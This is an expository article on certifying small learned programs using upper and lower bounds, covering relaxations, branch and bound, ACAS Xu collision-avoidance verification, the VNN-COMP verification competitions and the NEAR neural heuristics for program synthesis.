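# Certifying small learned programs with bounds from larger neural models

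## What a bound must show to exclude a violation

A small learned program is a compact piece of software produced from training data or by automatic search rather than written by hand. Examples include a decision tree with thirty branches, a controller built from a few dozen artificial neurons, a classifier that a program synthesizer assembled from a short list of allowed expressions, and a compressed neural network. Such a program can still be wrong despite its size, and the usual check, accuracy on held-out examples, covers only those examples. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, note that this check relies on a statistical assumption about where inputs come from and is too weak where safety is critical.

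Certification aims to prove that a statement about the program holds for every input in a stated set. Sometimes the attempt uses a second model, a neural network that is usually larger than the program. Whether this yields a proof depends on which quantity the network helps to bound, and on whether the bound is an upper or a lower one.

### Verification as a search for the worst input

A specification is a condition that a system's outputs or behaviour must satisfy for every input in a stated set. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write it as a precondition that picks out the inputs and a postcondition that the outputs must meet. For an image classifier, the precondition might cover every image within a small distance of a given photograph, and the postcondition might require the same label for all of them. Another common specification is monotonicity, which might require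 that a credit score never fall when income rises and nothing else changes.

Verification becomes a maximization problem once the specification has a number attached. The violation $v(p,x)$ of program $p$ on input $x$ is positive when the output breaks the specification and zero or negative when it does not. For the classifier it is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. The worst-case violation is the largest value over the set $X$ of allowed inputs:

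$$V(p) = \max_{x \in X} v(p,x)$$

The specification holds exactly when $V(p) \le 0$. If it places several constraints on the output, Dvijotham and colleagues verify each one separately, while Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, maximize the largest violation. Some papers use the equivalent formulation with the sign reversed. For example, *Fast and Complete* (2020) defines the property as $f(x) \ge 0$ and uses a lower bound on $f$ to verify it.

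Dvijotham and colleagues prove that computing $V(p)$ exactly is NP-hard for neural networks in general, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network, and most of the work goes into bounding $V(p)$ instead.

### Lower bounds refute, upper bounds prove

Testing an allowed input gives a lower bound on the maximum violation. If the input has a violation of −0.3, the maximum is at least −0.3. Testing gives only lower bounds, whether the inputs come from a held-out set or from an adversarial search, in which an optimizer looks for inputs with a high violation. If a lower bound is above zero, the specification is false, and anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the program on that input. The question remains open while all the lower bounds are at or below zero, however many inputs have been tested. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019)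 points out that gradient-based search can miss the global optimum, and Dvijotham and colleagues cite earlier work in which weak attacks led to wrong conclusions about a network's robustness.

An upper bound has to come from reasoning about all the allowed inputs together. The standard method is to solve a relaxation, a problem that allows every possibility in the original and may allow others. Adding possibilities cannot lower the maximum, so the relaxed maximum $U$ is at least the original maximum, $V(p) \le U$. If $U \le 0$, no violation exists. If $U > 0$, a violation may or may not exist, because the relaxed problem may reach its maximum at a combination of values that no real input produces.

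Take a controller that reads a deviation $x$ between −1 and 1 and returns a correction of size

$$p(x) = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$$

The specification requires that the correction $p(x)$ never exceed a limit $t$, so the violation is $p(x) - t$. The largest output in tests at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 is 0.5, which gives a lower bound of $0.5 - t$ on the largest violation. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound. It is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values so that the result covers every concrete run. Each of the two terms in $p(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2 and the upper bound is $2 - t$. The true largest output is 1, because $p(x)$ is the absolute value of $x$.

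| Limit $t$ | Lower bound from tests | Upper bound from intervals | Verdict | True worst-case violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | holds | −1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | broken | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | undecided | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.2 | undecided | 0.2 |

The specification holds with a limit of 1.5 and fails with a limit of 0.8. But the bounds have the same signs in both rows, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

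The upper bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and lets both reach 1, which would need $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once. Kern and colleagues show the same defect in a simpler case, where subtracting the interval from −1 to 1 from itself gives −2 to 2, although $x - x$ is always 0. Splitting the input range at zero tightens the controller's bound. On each half, one of the terms is always 0, so the upper bound drops to $1 - t$, which proves the limit of 1.5. For the limit of 0.8, the new upper bound is still positive, at 0.2, and a test at $x = 1$ finds a violation of exactly that size. Repeatedly splitting the input range in this way is called branch and bound.

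Practical tools often search for a violation and also try to prove that none exists. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the team behind NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, says the tool first tries a fixed number of samples in search of a counterexample. If that search fails, NNV then computes enclosures of the outputs, first coarse ones and then finer ones.

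### Soundness and completeness

A sound bound always lies on the stated side of the true value. A verification method is sound if every specification it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the specification or returns a real counterexample. Interval arithmetic without cutting is sound but incomplete, so it leaves some rows of the table undecided. Complete methods exist for networks made of piecewise linear units, but Dvijotham and colleagues note that they may need exponential time. Much research therefore uses relaxations that are fast but sometimes inconclusive.

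Papers define completeness differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. By that definition, an adversarial search that returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, since a true property has none. But the search is not sound, so its result is useless as a certificate. A stricter definition, which requires the verifier to return a proof or a counterexample, excludes it.

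Certification requires soundness above all, because an unsound method can certify a broken program, while an incomplete one only wastes time. The scoring in the yearly competition for neural network verifiers reflects this priority. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is that the property holds or that it is violated. A timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150 points. When two tools disagree, the organizers place the burden of proof on the one that reported a violation, since it can supply the input that causes the violation.

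Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small numerical tolerance, to allow for rounding. But this loosened the constraints, so one tool could prove the original specification while another returned a counterexample to the loosened one, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 the organizers therefore checked inputs with no tolerance. A counterexample whose output missed the constraints by at most 0.0001 still earned full points, but it could no longer be used as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof.

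Rounding also limits what a sound proof covers. A proof is always about a particular mathematical object, which may differ slightly from the one in use. Most verifiers bound the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations affects the result. In double precision, with rounding downward, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that such features of the hardware and software trigger, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as a possible solution. The attack assumes an adversary who prepares the network, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary networks go wrong.

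A statistical guarantee is weaker because it does not establish that a property holds for every input. It can show that violations are unlikely, but it cannot exclude them. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) distinguishes statistical guarantees, which quantify the probability that a property holds, from exact guarantees, one-sided bounds, and pairs of bounds that converge on the true value. NNV also has a statistical mode, based on conformal prediction. This mode copes better with large networks and large inputs, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

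### One program, every program, any program

The discussion so far has assumed a finished program. Program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, also deals with families of programs, which raise two further questions that are easy to confuse with the original one. A family typically comes from a partial program, which has holes to be filled with expressions from its language. Each way of filling all the holes gives a completion.

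Suppose the controller above adds a constant $c$ to its output, and $c$ is a hole that can be filled with any number from 0.5 to 1. The largest output of a completion is then $1 + c$, which is between 1.5 and 2. If the limit is 2, every completion meets the specification. If the limit is 1.2, none do, because the output at $x = 1$ is at least 1.5. If the limit is 1.7, the completions with $c \le 0.7$ pass and the rest fail.

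| Question | Quantity | What establishes "yes" | What establishes "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this program meet the specification? | $\max_x v(p,x)$ | an upper bound of zero or less | one input with a positive violation |
| Does every program in the family? | $\max_p \max_x v(p,x)$ | an upper bound of zero or less, over all programs and inputs | one program and one input with a positive violation |
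| Does any program in the family? | $\min_p \max_x v(p,x)$ | one program that provably meets it | a lower bound above zero |

At the limit of 1.7, the worst violation over the whole family is 0.3, which shows only that some completions of the partial program fail the specification. A synthesizer that discarded the partial program for that reason would also lose all the good completions. Discarding it is safe only when a sound lower bound shows that even the best completion breaks the specification somewhere.

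Synthesizers obtain such bounds as verifiers do, by computing an enclosure of all possible outputs. In the usual test, described in *Inductive Program Synthesis via Iterative Forward-Backward Abstract Interpretation* (2023), the synthesizer over-approximates the outputs of every program derivable from the partial program and discards all of those programs if the desired output lies outside the enclosure. In the example, the enclosure at $x = 1$ runs from 1.5 to 2. If the enclosure misses the allowed outputs at even one input, no completion can work. If it lies inside them at every input, all completions work. A partial overlap doesn't establish either result. Tighter enclosures decide more cases but take more computation, which *Presynthesis* (2026) treats as an obstacle in its own right.

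*Unrealizability Logic* (Kim, D'Antoni and Reps, 2022) gives a proof system for showing that no program in a language can do a given task. In one example, the task is to set $y$ to 10, but the language only allows programs that set $y$ to $x$ or to $x$ with 1 added any number of times. On the input $x = 15$, every program in this infinite family returns 15 or more. If the violation is the distance from 10, it is at least 5 for all of them, so this one input shows that they all fail. One input is not always enough. Suppose the only programs are one that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1, and the task is to return the input when it is 0 or 1. Each program fails on only one of the two inputs, and neither input rules out both programs. Kim and colleagues therefore prove, for all programs at once, that each handles at least one example wrongly.

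### How a neural model can supply the bound

A larger neural model contains a program if its possible behaviours include everything the program can do. The model is then a relaxation of the program, so an upper bound on the model's worst violation also holds for the program. Containment also works for families of programs, for example when a network replaces the missing part of an unfinished program. If the network can compute everything that any completion could, and nothing it can compute would meet the specification, then no completion can meet it. A violation by the larger model does not prove that the program violates the specification, because the program may be unable to behave that way.

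A larger network can also help if it is provably close to the program. Suppose the violations of the network and the program differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input. An upper bound $U$ for the network then gives an upper bound of $U + \varepsilon$ for the program. If $U = -0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the program's bound is $-0.1$, which excludes a violation. If $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the bound is $0.1$ and no longer excludes one. Here $\varepsilon$ measures error in the violation, so errors in label scores must be converted first. If each label's score can be off by 0.1, the difference between two scores can be off by 0.2.

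A surrogate is a network used in place of another system because it behaves similarly, and most surrogates come without any such $\varepsilon$. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of optimization over trained networks, explains why a good average fit can't replace it. Training fits the surrogate to a distribution of inputs, but optimization picks a single point, where the surrogate may be badly wrong. Verification is the same kind of optimization, so even a small average error doesn't bound the worst case.

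The remaining way is for the network to propose a certificate, an object that a checker can use to confirm that the specification holds, so nobody needs to trust the network. Sometimes the checker only has to evaluate a formula. Dvijotham and colleagues attach multipliers, called dual variables, to the constraints of the maximization problem and show that any choice of multipliers gives a valid upper bound, though a poor choice makes it loose. In other cases the checker has to test whether the proposed certificate is valid. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) train networks on random runs of a hardware design and then use a satisfiability solver to check whether the trained network is a valid proof about all runs. This approach is useful because, as they write, "checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one".

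Checking a proof means trusting the checker instead of the verifier or the training code. The checker is normally a much smaller program, but it can still have errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker inside Marabou, a well-known verifier, computes in floating point, and argues for checkers that are themselves formally verified. The translation of the specification into solver queries also needs checking, because a correct proof about a query does not establish that the query expresses the intended specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system that counts a solver's answer as certified only when independent checkers accept it. The system's developers separately validated the last step of the translation that produces the queries.

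## Verifying a small network directly: aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu (the unmanned version of Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware, and then trained neural networks as a possible replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that an array of 45 networks can replace the table using less than 3 MB. A verifier can work on these networks directly, without a second model, so they provide a baseline for certificates obtained through a larger model.

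### Ten properties of 45 networks

The full system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers reduced the last two to a few fixed values and made one network for each combination. Each network therefore has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total, and about 13,000 parameters. Each hidden neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's five outputs are scores for the possible advice ("clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, or a weak or strong right turn), and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

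Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the inputs between the tested ones unchecked. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties and checked each over a whole region of inputs with their own verifier, also called Reluplex. Five of the ten show the range of outcomes.

| Property | Requirement | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | proved for 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
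| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | timeout on 1 network | – |
| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | broken by 1 network | 11.1 hours |

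A proof of property 1 took 2.7 hours per network on average, and a proof of property 3 took 11 minutes. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and it confirmed a discrepancy also seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address the discrepancy.

These times look slow now, but general-purpose solvers did much worse. Katz and colleagues gave several such solvers eight simpler queries with a limit of four hours each. The SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none. The optimization package Gurobi solved three in about a second each, but timed out whenever it had to consider separate cases for a neuron. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

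### Bounding one neuron, then a network

The difficulty is that each ReLU can be either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, outputting 0. Once a verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find its largest violation. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ combinations of states, so a usable method has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

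Interval propagation does much of this work. Suppose a neuron computes the sum $z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ and each $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. The sum is then at most

$$b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j l_j$$

Swapping $u_j$ and $l_j$ gives the lower bound. For every allowed input, the neuron is active if both bounds of $z$ are positive and inactive if both are negative. In either case, the neuron is called stable. Only unstable neurons, whose bounds fall on either side of zero, need a case distinction.

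Take one unstable ReLU, $y = \max(0,x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. Intervals give $0 \le y \le 1$ and lose the connection between $x$ and $y$, so they allow $y = 1$ at $x = -1$. The triangle relaxation keeps part of the connection. For an input between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, it requires

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the last condition becomes $y \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)$. The three lines enclose a triangle with corners at $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which has a quarter of the area of the interval box. The triangle is exact at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, but at $x = 0$ it allows any output from 0 to 0.5, although the true output is 0.

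The triangle relaxation gives the true maximum, without any splitting, for the controller in the previous section, which returns $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. The upper lines of its two ReLUs are $\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)$, which add up to 1 for every $x$. Intervals gave an upper bound of 2.

A small change defeats it. Let

$$q(x) = \max(0,x) - \max(0,2x-1)$$

on the same range. The output climbs to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$, so a limit of 0.6 holds. Intervals let the first term reach 1 while the second is 0, which gives an upper bound of 1. The triangle does better, but at $x = 0.5$ it still lets the first term be 0.75 instead of 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.75, and the limit of 0.6 remains unproved.

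Solving a linear program with a triangle for every unstable neuron is slow on large networks. Linear bound propagation, the method behind CROWN and its successors, is a cheaper alternative. It replaces the two lower lines of the triangle by a single line $y \ge \alpha z$, where the slope $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. It then substitutes these lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the inputs. For $q$, using the slope $\alpha$ for the second ReLU gives

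$$q(x) \le \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - 2\alpha\right)x + \tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha$$

The largest value of the right-hand side is 1 when $\alpha = 0$, 3 when $\alpha = 1$, and 0.75 when $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{4}$, which matches the triangle. Every slope gives a sound bound, just as every choice of dual variables does, so a tool can search for a good slope without risking a false proof. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches by gradient ascent on a graphics processor, as its developers explain in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues.

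### Why a tighter relaxation is not enough

The failure on $q$ is an example of the single-neuron convex barrier. A relaxation that treats each ReLU separately cannot give exact bounds for ReLU networks in general, and the triangle is the tightest such relaxation. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites an earlier proof that the triangle cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

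One remedy is to relax several neurons together, which works for $q$. The tightest convex region around the values that $x$ and the two ReLU outputs can take together gives an upper bound of exactly 0.5. Multi-neuron relaxations had also given tighter bounds in experiments, but it was unclear whether enough computing power would make them exact. Mao and colleagues prove that it would not, even if the relaxation captures all the neurons in each layer together as tightly as possible.

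The example network has two inputs between −1 and 1. Its first layer turns them into two non-negative numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The first layer can output $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$, but never their midpoint, $(1,1)$. Any convex region that contains the first two points must also contain the midpoint, where the final output would be 0. The network's true minimum output is 1, so it meets the requirement that the output be at least 0.5, but no convex relaxation that works one layer at a time can prove this.

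For any number $T$, some network makes the relaxed bound wrong by at least $T$. Relaxing any fixed number of layers jointly doesn't help either, and Mao and colleagues extend the result to other common activation functions, such as tanh. They find two ways to overcome this limitation. One is to rewrite the network as an equivalent one with additional, carefully chosen neurons, which works for multi-neuron relaxations but not for single-neuron ones. The other is to divide the input region into convex pieces and bound each piece separately, which requires fewer pieces with multi-neuron relaxations than with single-neuron ones.

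### Splitting into cases until none is left

Complete verifiers get past the barrier with branch and bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Put the whole problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and compute a relaxed bound for it.
3. If the bound excludes a violation, drop the problem.
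4. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU and put two new problems in the queue, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
5. Repeat until the queue is empty, which proves the specification.

The two new problems cover every possible input, so proving both proves the original. Each split also removes the relaxation error of one neuron and usually tightens the bounds on later ones. Once every neuron in a problem is fixed, the network is linear there and the bound is exact, so any violation the bound still allows is real. Tools also run test inputs during the search and stop as soon as one breaks the specification.

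For $q$, one split is enough. If the first ReLU is active, it outputs $x$, and the upper bound drops to 0.5. If it is inactive, $x$ is at most 0, so both ReLUs and the network output 0. Both cases stay below 0.6, so the limit holds. With a limit of 0.4, the active case would remain unproven, and running the program at $x = 0.5$ would give a counterexample.

Reluplex also splits on neurons, but it delays doing so. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by letting a ReLU's output temporarily not match its input. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons made the bounds tight enough to settle the rest. The proofs of property 1 still needed 1.5 million splits in total, although the splits were nested only 47 deep on average, out of a possible 300.

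Much current research tries to reduce the number of cases a verifier has to bound. Ren and colleagues observed that the bound nearly always improves from one split to the next, so their tool makes several splits at once and backtracks if it has split too far. This cut the average verification time by 17 to 30% on 500 image-classification queries.

### The ACAS Xu networks in the yearly competition

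The ACAS Xu networks are still a benchmark in the yearly verification competition. The benchmark checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on one network, for a total of 186 queries. The 2025 competition limited each query to 116 seconds so that the whole set would fit into six hours. Reluplex took 50 hours to prove property 6 alone.

The strongest tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first in the 2026 competition and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. This track includes ACAS Xu and image classifiers with millions of parameters. Marabou started as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a rebuilt version and reports its results in the 2023 competition, but Marabou was not among the 13 tools that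 competed in 2026.

The 2026 results also give some idea of what case splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, was a deliberately minimal tool that searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 specifications, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of that gap comes from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, the shortfall was much larger in proofs than in counterexamples, as one would expect from the theory of relaxations.

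Some newer benchmarks are deliberately harder versions of old ones. The tool ReluSplitter, for example, takes earlier queries, including some on ACAS Xu, and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. According to the ReluSplitter paper, many older queries are now either too easy or too hard to tell good verifiers apart.

### Hardness, size and the width of the input region

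Katz and colleagues show why exact verification is NP-hard by translating a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to be true. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate the clause:

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (a + b + c))$$

The result is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, so its output reaches $n$ only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A few more neurons can enforce that the inputs are 0 or 1. A verifier that quickly decided whether the output can reach $n$ would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do in general.

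This is a worst-case statement, and difficulty in practice varies a lot even among networks of the same size. All the ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons, yet property 3 took minutes per network and property 7 timed out. Difficulty also depends heavily on the width of the input region, because a wider region leaves more neurons unstable. Katz and colleagues also tested whether the advice stays the same when every input moves by at most $\delta$ from a given point. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at $\delta = 0.01$ and about four hours at $\delta = 0.1$.

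The number of inputs affects which splitting strategy is practical. With five inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges, and cutting each range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes. Doing the same for a 784-pixel image gives $10^{784}$ boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits the inputs for small problems and the neurons for larger networks.

The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Verifiers can fail even on moderately large networks when the specifications are hard. One set of 60 queries in 2026 uses convolutional image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to certify. Its designer chose 18 of the queries from those that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

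A small program is therefore well suited to direct verification, especially if it has few inputs. A larger network used to help with the proof may have more unstable neurons than the program has neurons in total.

### What the properties leave out

Property 2 shows how a specification can be wrong. It requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex checked 36 networks and found counterexamples for 35 of them. This behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep recommending it even when the intruder is far away.

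A more serious gap is that none of the ten properties requires the aircraft to avoid a collision. They describe the advice at a single moment, while a collision depends on how both aircraft move over many seconds. Proving safety therefore also requires a model of that movement. Katz and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest combining their method with an existing analysis of the lookup table that identifies the regions where following the advice is safe.

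For some tasks, it is hard to define the set of inputs. One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, concerns classifiers that detect, among other things, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The specification should cover every rewording of a sentence that keeps its meaning, but nobody can write that set as a formula. The designers therefore generated rewordings, converted each into a list of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing them all. A proof covers every point in the box, but some points may not correspond to any sentence, and rewordings the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box.

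The formal language also limits which properties people can specify. The competition's original format could not express properties involving several networks and had no trigonometric functions. A benchmark on power grids worked around this by building the constraint-violation formulas into the network under test. A new version of the format, released in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification. Two new sets of ACAS Xu queries, one on monotonicity, are available only in this version.

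### When the verifier is wrong

The bounds above are sound in exact arithmetic, but most verifiers, including Reluplex, use floating-point numbers because exact fractions are much slower. Reluplex measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 simplex steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness, so the first proofs about ACAS Xu were not proofs in the strict sense. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit rounding, which shows that this gap can matter when someone deliberately takes advantage of it.

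Ordinary benchmarks are poor at exposing such errors, because nobody notices when a verifier wrongly reports that a specification holds unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this with queries whose answers are known in advance. Every specification in SoundnessBench is false, so a tool that reports a proof on it almost certainly has a bug. Some of the counterexamples are deliberately hidden where standard attacks have difficulty finding them. SAT ReLU uses the hardness argument as a test, encoding 100 formulas as small networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without.

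In 2026 the organizers recorded 94 incorrect results for fourth-place NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had the most incorrect results, 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

A low count of incorrect results is not evidence of soundness either, because a program that guesses well can also achieve one. SobolBox samples inputs, looks for more extreme outputs near the best samples, and answers "holds" if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider and contain a violation that the search missed, so the answer is an informed guess, and SobolBox's developer calls it unsound. The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 "holds" answers and recorded only two incorrect results for it.

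Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Vibecheck solved 3,108 queries, and the organizers recorded no incorrect results. Its 1,161 counterexamples can be confirmed by running the networks on them, but its 1,947 "holds" answers depend on the correctness of code that a language model largely wrote.

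Proof-producing verifiers would remove most of this dependence. Branch and bound suits this because a finished run is a tree of cases, with a bound for each final case that excludes a violation. An independent checker can confirm that the cases cover every possibility and recompute each bound. The proof can be very large, since a tree with a million splits has about a million final cases to check. Katz and colleagues named externally checkable proofs as a goal in 2017. Nine years later the competition still accepts "holds" without a proof, though Ladner and colleagues list a proof requirement as a longer-term aim.

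## Replacing the unfinished part of a program with a neural network

A verifier needs a finished program, but a synthesizer spends most of its time on unfinished ones and has to decide which are worth completing. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) proposed filling each missing part with a neural network, training the resulting hybrid on the data, and using its loss to estimate how good the best completion could be. The method is called NEAR, for Neural Admissible Relaxation.

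An estimate of the remaining cost is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. A search that uses such an estimate can discard an unfinished program without losing the best one. NEAR argues that its estimate is admissible because, if the network can do whatever any completion could do, the network's lowest loss cannot be higher than any completion's. The networks are usually larger than the expressions they replace but small by current standards, with at most 25 units each.

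### Programs with trainable parts

NEAR's programs classify sequences, such as the movements of two mice over successive video frames. Each program has an architecture $\alpha$, which is its code, and parameters $\theta$, which are numbers in the code that training adjusts. A grammar generates the architectures using rules that replace a hole, or unfinished part, with an input, a constant, an arithmetic operation, a conditional or an operation on a whole sequence. Many of these replacements contain new holes. The operation "map" applies one expression to each frame separately, while "mapprefix" applies a function to the sequence up to the current frame. The trainable parts are weighted sums of selected inputs plus a constant.

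Gradient descent needs outputs that change smoothly with the parameters, so the conditional "if $a > 0$ then $b$ else $c$" computes a blend:

$$\sigma(\beta a)\,b + \big(1 - \sigma(\beta a)\big)\,c$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the blend approaches an ordinary conditional as $\beta$ grows. The experiments used $\beta = 1$, which makes the switch between branches gradual. One learned program decides whether one mouse is sniffing the other. It uses the accelerations if $0.0217d - 0.2785$ is positive, where $d$ is the distance feature, and the distance otherwise. Read as an ordinary conditional, the program would ignore the accelerations at $d = 0$, but the blend gives them a weight of 0.43, so a proof about the ordinary conditional would not cover the program that runs.

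### Searching through unfinished programs

The search starts from a single hole and applies one grammar rule at a time. For example, it might turn the hole into "map(hole)", then into "map(if hole then hole else hole)". Each rule has a structural cost of zero or more, and $s(u)$ is the sum of the costs of the rules used to build the partial program $u$. The total cost of a finished program $\alpha$ is $s(\alpha) + \zeta(\alpha,\theta)$, where $\zeta$ is its prediction error. The goal is to find the program with the lowest total cost, which balances simplicity against accuracy.

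The cost-to-go $J(u)$ is the lowest cost that any completion adds to $u$:

$$J(u) = \min_{\alpha,\,\theta}\big[\,s(\alpha) - s(u) + \zeta(\alpha,\theta)\,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ ranges over all completions of $u$. Computing $J(u)$ directly would mean training every completion, and there may be infinitely many. NEAR instead puts a network of the right type in each hole, for example a recurrent network where the input is a sequence. It trains the networks' weights $\omega$ together with the parameters $\theta_u$ that the partial program already has. The heuristic is the lowest loss the hybrid can reach:

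$$h(u) = \min_{\omega,\,\theta_u} \zeta\big(u,(\theta_u,\omega)\big)$$

This number is informative because the finished part of the program limits what the network can do. In "map(hole)", the network processes one frame at a time. If the right label depends on earlier frames, the loss stays high however well the network is trained, and the search can try "mapprefix" instead.

Shah and colleagues used the heuristic in two search algorithms. The first, A*, keeps a list of unfinished programs, called the frontier, and expands the one with the lowest score $f(u) = s(u) + h(u)$. It stops when a finished program has the lowest score. The second, depth-first branch and bound, stores the lowest-scoring finished program found so far, called the incumbent, and discards any unfinished program that has a higher score.

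### What the lemma guarantees

Suppose that for every completion of $u$, with any parameters, some setting of the networks gives the hybrid a loss at most $\varepsilon$ higher. The hybrid's minimum is then at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest loss of any completion. Completing the program can only add structural cost, so

$$h(u) \;\le\; \min_{\alpha,\,\theta} \zeta(\alpha,\theta) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \min_{\alpha,\,\theta}\big[\,s(\alpha) - s(u) + \zeta(\alpha,\theta)\,\big] + \varepsilon \;=\; J(u) + \varepsilon$$

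A heuristic with this property is $\varepsilon$-admissible. Now let $C^*$ be the cost of the best program, and suppose A* returns a different program $G$. At that moment the frontier still holds some unfinished program $u$ that leads to the best one, so $s(u) + J(u) = C^*$. A* preferred $G$ to $u$, which gives

$$\text{cost}(G) \;\le\; s(u) + h(u) \;\le\; s(u) + J(u) + \varepsilon \;=\; C^* + \varepsilon$$

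A* therefore returns a program within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

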